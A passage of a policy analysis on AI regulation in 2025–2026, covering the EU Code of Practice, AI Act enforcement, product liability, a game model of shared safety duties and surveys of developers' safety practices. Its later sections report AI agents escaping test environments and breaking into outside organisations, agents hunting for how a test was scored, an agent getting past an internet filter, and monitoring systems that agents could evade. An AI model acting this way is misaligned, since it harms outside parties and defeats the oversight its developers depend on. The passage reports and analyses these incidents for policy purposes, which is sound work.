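The Code also covers alignment more directly than GSA's contract clause or the chip licences do. It lists a model's propensities, such as a tendency to deceive or to resist changes to its goals, among the sources of risk that developers must consider. No fully reliable test for these propensities exists, so the Code in effect calls for the best test available. Officials need enough expertise to tell whether developers are using it.

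Incident reports are due within five days for a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, and within ten days for a death. These duties cover more than California's SB 53, which probably did not require OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did notify the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

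The Code also commits companies to assigning internal responsibility for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. A company could assign these roles on paper and change nothing else, so the Code also requires it to give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power, which is harder to fake.

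### Signatories and holdouts

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories are small firms whose models pose no systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not apply to them.

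xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code and criticised the copyright provisions as overreach, so it was evidently not objecting to the cost of the safety measures. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

There is no good evidence that signing the Code changed how developers behave. Signatories tend to have better reputations for safety, but they had them before they signed. Two weeks before the Commission announced the first signatories, the July 2025 AI Safety Index, a set of expert grades, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between C+ and C−, Meta a D and DeepSeek an F. Companies that already followed most of the Code had the least to lose by signing, so a simple comparison of signatories with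 non-signatories would exaggerate the effect of signing.

A better test would use measures that went beyond common practice in 2025, such as external evaluation of every major new model. If signatories began doing this after August 2025 and Meta did not, the Code would be a plausible cause. Outsiders can't easily run this test, because the full model reports go to the AI Office in confidence. The Act also applies to companies that did not sign, such as Meta, so they might adopt the same measures anyway, which would obscure the Code's influence.

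### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion, far more than under SB 53. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

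The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. The first asked about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

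Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the safety questions went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some from China. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*, she added that the Commission had sent them guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. This guidance is the clearest sign so far that the office wants more external evaluation. External evaluation also suits an office with limited staff, because evaluators do much of the technical work before officials read the results.

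OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

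The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that it does not cover a model's escape from a test environment. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official's reading fits the Act's purpose, since a victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. It fits the text less well, because the text exempts the activity without mentioning its effects. If the lawyers are right, the Act gives developers no reason to secure their test environments until a model is nearly ready for release.

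The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer by early December. An executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) expects more orders to correct faults than large fines in the first year. According to the same article, the office can learn what companies leave out from employees, who can report anonymously, and from firms that build on another company's model, which can complain if the developer withholds information they are entitled to. GSA's contractors have no comparable way to put pressure on model developers.

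### Liability for defective software

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive written mainly for physical goods. Member states must write it into national law, and national courts will hear the claims.

The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. OpenAI and the families suing it in San Francisco still dispute whether software is a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. It is less clear whether bad advice from a chatbot makes the software defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an inaccurate health column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue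 that a chatbot's answer is information, like the column, and a claimant could reply that the fault lies in the software that generated it.

Liability is strict, but the claimant must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, which is difficult with a system that even its developer cannot fully explain. The directive helps in several ways:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
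- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, so ignorance of a documented danger is no defence, as in American law. But a developer that publishes the first study of a new danger ends this defence for the whole industry, including itself. Some member states may exclude the defence.

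Companies remain responsible for defects that arise after sale while they still control the product, including those caused by a missing security update. This gives them a reason to monitor their products and repair them promptly, especially models in the cloud. They also have a reason to document their compliance with safety rules, because a breach can shift the burden of proof. Warnings help them less, since a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

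Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged private property or lost private data. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used it to sue over the July attack. The directive also has the same gaps as American tort law in covering diffuse and catastrophic harm.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

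The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 for fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It could have helped people whose losses product liability law does not cover, such as a job applicant whom a hiring system had unlawfully rejected.

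In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Several governments and industry groups thought that the AI Act and the new product directive made the proposal unnecessary. The Commission was also trying to cut regulation, and the announcement came in the same week that the US vice president criticised European AI rules in Paris. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, blamed lobbying by large technology companies. The official reason is credible, since the talks had made little progress in more than two years, but the other factors may also have contributed.

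The withdrawal matters most for companies that use AI. An employer that deploys a biased hiring system is not its manufacturer, so the product directive gives the employer no reason to test the system. The AI Act and discrimination law still give it a reason, but a rejected applicant may struggle to get evidence of the bias.

### When a duty on one firm lets another do less

The AI Act divides duties between model developers and the companies that build on their models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show why this division matters. Their game has a general-purpose developer and a specialist, such as a company that adapts a model to summarise doctors' notes. It proceeds in four steps:

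1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms.
2. The firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to safety level β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to β₁ and sells the product, or gives up.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, because customers pay more for a safer product. If δ is the developer's share, the profits are

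developer: δ·β₁ − β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)·β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster the more of it a firm does. With an equal split, the formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety level | Developer supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
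| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum safety level of 0.40 gives the developer a reason to do no safety work, even though the product already exceeds that level. The specialist must reach 0.40 even without the developer's help, so by doing nothing the developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue. Without the rule, the specialist would add only 0.25 and revenue would fall much further, so doing no safety work would not pay. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the developer to a food supplier that relaxes its quality checks because the law makes restaurants inspect every ingredient.

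When the two firms split revenue equally, the rule lowers safety at any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50. Laufer and colleagues prove that some range of minimums has this effect whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated safety level cannot lower safety, but a minimum of 0.60 leaves the specialist with no profit.

A rule that binds both firms works best in this example, and both earn more than they would without a rule. An informal promise would not achieve this, because if the developer supplied 0.50 in advance, the specialist would maximise its own profit by adding only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. Under the rule, each firm can rely on the other to do its part, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

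Laufer says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out, but real specialists often cannot find or repair flaws in someone else's AI model. A developer's neglect could therefore do more damage than the example suggests. But a developer with many customers may continue its safety work to protect its reputation, even if one of them faces a rule.

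The AI Act already binds developers and will bind most makers of high-risk systems from December 2027. Binding developers first does no harm in the simple game, because the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever the developer supplies. GSA's clause is closer to the risky case, because it places duties on an integrator that runs a downloaded model but may place none on the model's developer.

The Product Liability Directive also covers both firms. If a faulty model makes the finished product defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either firm. Neither can exclude that liability by contract, but they can agree between themselves who ultimately pays. A large developer could make a small specialist promise to reimburse it for any damages, and would then have less reason to invest in safety as long as the specialist can afford to pay.

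## Which safety measures developers have adopted, with and without a rule

American and European laws now require the largest AI developers to have a safety framework, but Anthropic published one in September 2023, before any of those laws existed. A rule makes a difference only if developers would have done less without it. The most useful evidence is therefore what developers do when no contract, court, licence or statute requires it.

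### What the surveys measured

In 2023 and 2024 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 16 AI companies, including promises to attack their own models to find faults and to protect unreleased weights. It set no penalties and created no way to monitor the companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 and Apple met four.

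*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked the 12 safety frameworks published by December 2025 for nine common elements. All 12 included safeguards against misuse and 11 included plans for securing model weights, but only seven addressed how to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science cannot be the only reason for the low scores.

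The broadest survey is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Five of the companies answered its questionnaire.

| Survey | Sample | Scoring | Result | Evidence supplied by the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Average 53%, range 13% to 83% | All |
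| METR | 12 frameworks | Presence of nine elements | Each element appears in 7 to 12 frameworks | All |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | Median 18%, range 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) | All |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies | Expert grades based on 37 indicators | 0.33 (Mistral) to 2.66 (Anthropic) out of 4.3 | Most, with some outside tests and press reports |

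These surveys provide little evidence of whether developers use the measures in practice. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

The surveys also record what outsiders can see, so measures that are easy to check will look more common than those that are hard to check, even if no rule influenced either. This bias can be mistaken for institutional selection. In the study by Wang and colleagues, every company had reported its models' capabilities, but 11 of the 16 scored zero on the security of model weights. Some of those 11 may have had poor security, and others may have had good reasons not to describe it.

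### Measures with and without a rule

Most figures in the next table come from these surveys, so they cover different groups of companies. "None" means none of the rules discussed so far requires the measure by name.

| Measure | Rule that asks for it | On paper | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | State laws, EU Code | 12 companies by December 2025 | Few outside checks |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | EU Code; SB 53 requires developers to describe them | 9 of 12 frameworks set capability thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind document theirs most fully |
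| Security of weights | EU Code; SB 53 requires a description | 11 of 12 frameworks | Public evidence from 5 of 16 companies in 2024 |
| Safeguards against misuse | EU Code; in effect, the export order on Fable 5 | 12 of 12 frameworks | Government testers have checked Anthropic's |
| Whistleblower policy | SB 53 and Illinois law | Published by 2 of 9 companies, partly shared by 2 more | Several companies' records contradict their policies |
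| Outside evaluation | EU Code; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Promised to varying degrees | Regular at OpenAI and Anthropic, but rarely independent of the developer |
| Trials of how much AI helps people do harm | None | In a few companies' tests | None on the leading models graded in 2026 |
| Alignment and interpretability research | None | Part of the leading developers' plans | Published by several developers, with uncertain effect on risk |
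| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | None | A leading approach to detecting misbehaviour | Little outside evidence |
| Pausing development | EU Code, if the risk is unacceptable | 8 of 12 frameworks in December 2025, with four companies' pledges weakened or dropped by mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | None | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | Too early to judge |

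Trials with human volunteers fit institutional selection best. Researchers give some volunteers an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets with a dangerous task. No rule requires such trials by name, and the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one on the model the institute graded. But the trials are also slow and expensive, which could explain their absence equally well. Anthropic had run some for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, before any state law on frontier AI was in force.

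The whistleblower policies look more like adoption on paper. The experts credited companies with anonymous channels and some protection from retaliation, but even the best policies scored close to zero on procedures for investigating reports. The experts also faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. It is much easier for an official to confirm that a reporting channel exists than to find out whether staff dare to use it.

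### Research and monitoring that no rule requires

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all do alignment and interpretability research. Institutional selection should work against such research, because officials cannot easily judge it and no rule gives credit for it. The index's experts graded these three companies above the other six on preparing for extreme risks, mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers, but the highest grade was D+.

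This is consistent with the decision rule from the first section, because a developer may gain enough from safety research to do it without being asked. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, and researchers who care about safety may prefer an employer that lets them work on it. These benefits are probably larger for research that improves today's products than for research on whether a future model might hide its aims. The research shows that developers adopt some measures that no rule rewards, but it doesn't show that they do enough. None of the four surveys measures spending on safety research, so they can't be used to determine whether compliance work has drawn staff away from it.

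Some of the experts doubted the research itself. One objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention", and another pointed out that some harm comes from models that please their users too well. These objections are fair warnings against depending on one method, but weaker arguments against the research, since a developer can hardly prevent a fault it cannot detect.

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the notes a model writes while working through a problem to look for signs of cheating or deception. GSA's contract clause calls for a record of an agent's steps but excludes the model's internal reasoning. Developers have their own reason to monitor that reasoning, because they let agents work on their code and computers and need to catch any that misbehave. The method fails if the notes don't reflect how the model reached its answer, which is why one of the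 experts considered it untrustworthy.

In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the internal monitoring and security systems that Anthropic uses to watch agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. This is better evidence than a policy document because it confirms that the systems were running, and also that an agent or an intruder could have evaded parts of them.

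Few outsiders see how developers use their own models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with little external oversight. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code now require periodic reports that could cover this use. OpenAI was the only company to report to the index how its external tests related to internal use, and some of those tests ended only after many employees had begun using the model.

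### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Those agents seem mainly to have been looking for information on how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

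Both companies then stopped some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped external tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, testing and use that involved tools for its most capable models.

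These pauses are the strongest evidence against institutional selection. No procurement, liability, export or disclosure rule required them, and delay hurts a developer in close competition. Their details also match the incidents more closely than they match any rule. The June export order concerned misuse of a released model, whereas the pauses applied to training and testing, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

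But the companies had other reasons to stop. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits and investigations, and the Commerce Department had just shown that it could make Anthropic withdraw two models in an evening. A reputation for losing control of agents would also badly hurt companies that sell them to businesses. It is impossible to separate these fears from concern about the danger itself. Both companies also acted only after agents had reached outside systems, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether they would stop because of a test result alone.

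### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to ANI. Embedded evaluators work inside the company over a longer period, so they could notice problems that a short test before release would miss.

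No law required these pledges, but Illinois had enacted its audit law in July, and the EU's AI Office had asked developers about external evaluation in August. The pledges may have been partly an attempt to shape or soften later requirements, but they still go further than the compliance audits in the Illinois law.

OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed outside testing long before any law required it. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations done in partnership with developers from March 2023, when METR tested GPT-4 and Claude, to September 2026, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5. METR evaluated the Chinese models on the list, from DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. Given this record, some outside evaluation would probably continue without a rule.

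How much an embedded evaluator can do will depend on the terms of access. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to confidential information under private contracts and can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. An evaluator who sees everything but needs the developer's permission to report it would help the developer find faults without giving outsiders much assurance.

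### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic added the new condition to its promise to pause because of competition. The concern is serious. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world could end up no safer. But if every developer waits for the others, none of them stops. The condition also releases Anthropic from its promise in a close race, when outsiders would most need to rely on it.

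The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries did the same under terms everyone could verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a durable alternative.

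Competition explains the change better than SB 53 does. The law may have contributed, since it had come into force less than two months earlier and makes strict promises legally riskier than vague ones. But its penalties are tiny compared with the cost of halting a major training run. In 2025, before the law was in force, Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened commitments, as well as frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

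SB 53 changed what Anthropic had to disclose. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could demand a justification. By February 2026, the law required the company to publish its reasons for a revision, but not to keep its original promise.

Version 3.0 took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum over military use. Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite his threats but dropped a promise that no buyer had attacked. If procurement pressure alone had driven these decisions, Anthropic would have dropped the restrictions and kept the promise. It lost some customers over the restrictions, but a long pause could have made it lose its place among the leading developers.

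The summer's pauses also show that written commitments can be poor predictors of conduct. Anthropic weakened its promise in February but paused some of its work a few months later. A survey of the framework alone would have recorded a decline in safety and missed the pause.

### Did the law copy the companies?

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety techniques partly to influence the law. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company can try to avoid a law by encrypting data in the hope that privacy rules will no longer apply. It can help change a law by developing its own tests and standards, then presenting itself as the technical authority whose voluntary methods regulators should adopt.

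The clearest support for this comes from what companies have told lawmakers. In 2024 Amodei argued that the "nascency" of AI evaluation was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI made a similar point in 2023 when it urged the US government to help such tests mature. These statements show that companies use the state of the science in political arguments, but not that they developed the tests for that purpose. The argument that the tests were immature was also partly true, and Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques are ineffective.

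The dates support the narrower claim that legislators copied existing practice:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | First companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | First safety framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul; four more join later |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 |
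| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act |
| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 |

In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that major AI developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Government pressure may still have influenced the earliest frameworks, since the first came two months after the White House commitments, when EU lawmakers were already negotiating the AI Act.

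Rules can also shape what companies do. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, one of the EU Code's four named risks, to its framework two months after the Code appeared. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had also signed the Code, but their frameworks did not list manipulation as a main risk in METR's December 2025 comparison. These companies may cover it in the documents they send to the AI Office. The public evidence suggests the Code had some influence on Google DeepMind, but is unclear for the others.

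The Seoul promise probably affected when companies published their safety frameworks. It set the February 2025 Paris summit as the deadline, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and several others published theirs that month. Falling costs or customer demand probably would not have produced such a cluster. A deadline without a penalty could therefore get companies to publish a document, though not all did. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the promised framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral among those without one.

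### Which comparisons can show cause

To estimate a rule's effect, one can compare the change among companies under the rule with the change among similar companies outside it:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

A rule's effect can be estimated by subtracting the change in other companies' scores from the change in the scores of companies under the rule, over the same period. If the scores of companies under the rule rise from 40 to 60 while the others' rise from 30 to 45, the estimated effect is 20 − 15 = 5 points. The subtraction removes changes that affect everyone, such as cheaper tests, but the estimate is reliable only if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

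The White House study cannot be used to estimate how much the commitments changed companies' practices, because all the companies it scored had made the commitments and none had been scored beforehand. Companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and those that signed two months later scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its practices already fitted the commitments better.

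The Safety Index's repeated grades allow a crude comparison between companies that signed the EU Code and one that did not. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta, which had refused to sign, rose from D to D+. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, fell from D to F, and Anthropic, which signed the full Code, stayed at C+. The grades give no sign that signing improved a company's safety practices, but they are too weak to rule it out. The sample is tiny, the index added two indicators between editions, its evidence ends two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and the AI Act binds Meta even though it did not sign the Code.

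A better test of whether rules change safety frameworks is becoming possible. *Silent Revision* (2026) collects every public version of 12 developers' frameworks, along with the developers' accounts of each change. Researchers could score the versions from before and after SB 53 took effect, then compare developers above the law's $500 million revenue threshold with those below it. The EU Code would still complicate the comparison, as would other differences between large and small developers. The comparison would also cover only what companies write. Measuring what they do would require repeated access to their internal records, which a few outside evaluators are only beginning to get.
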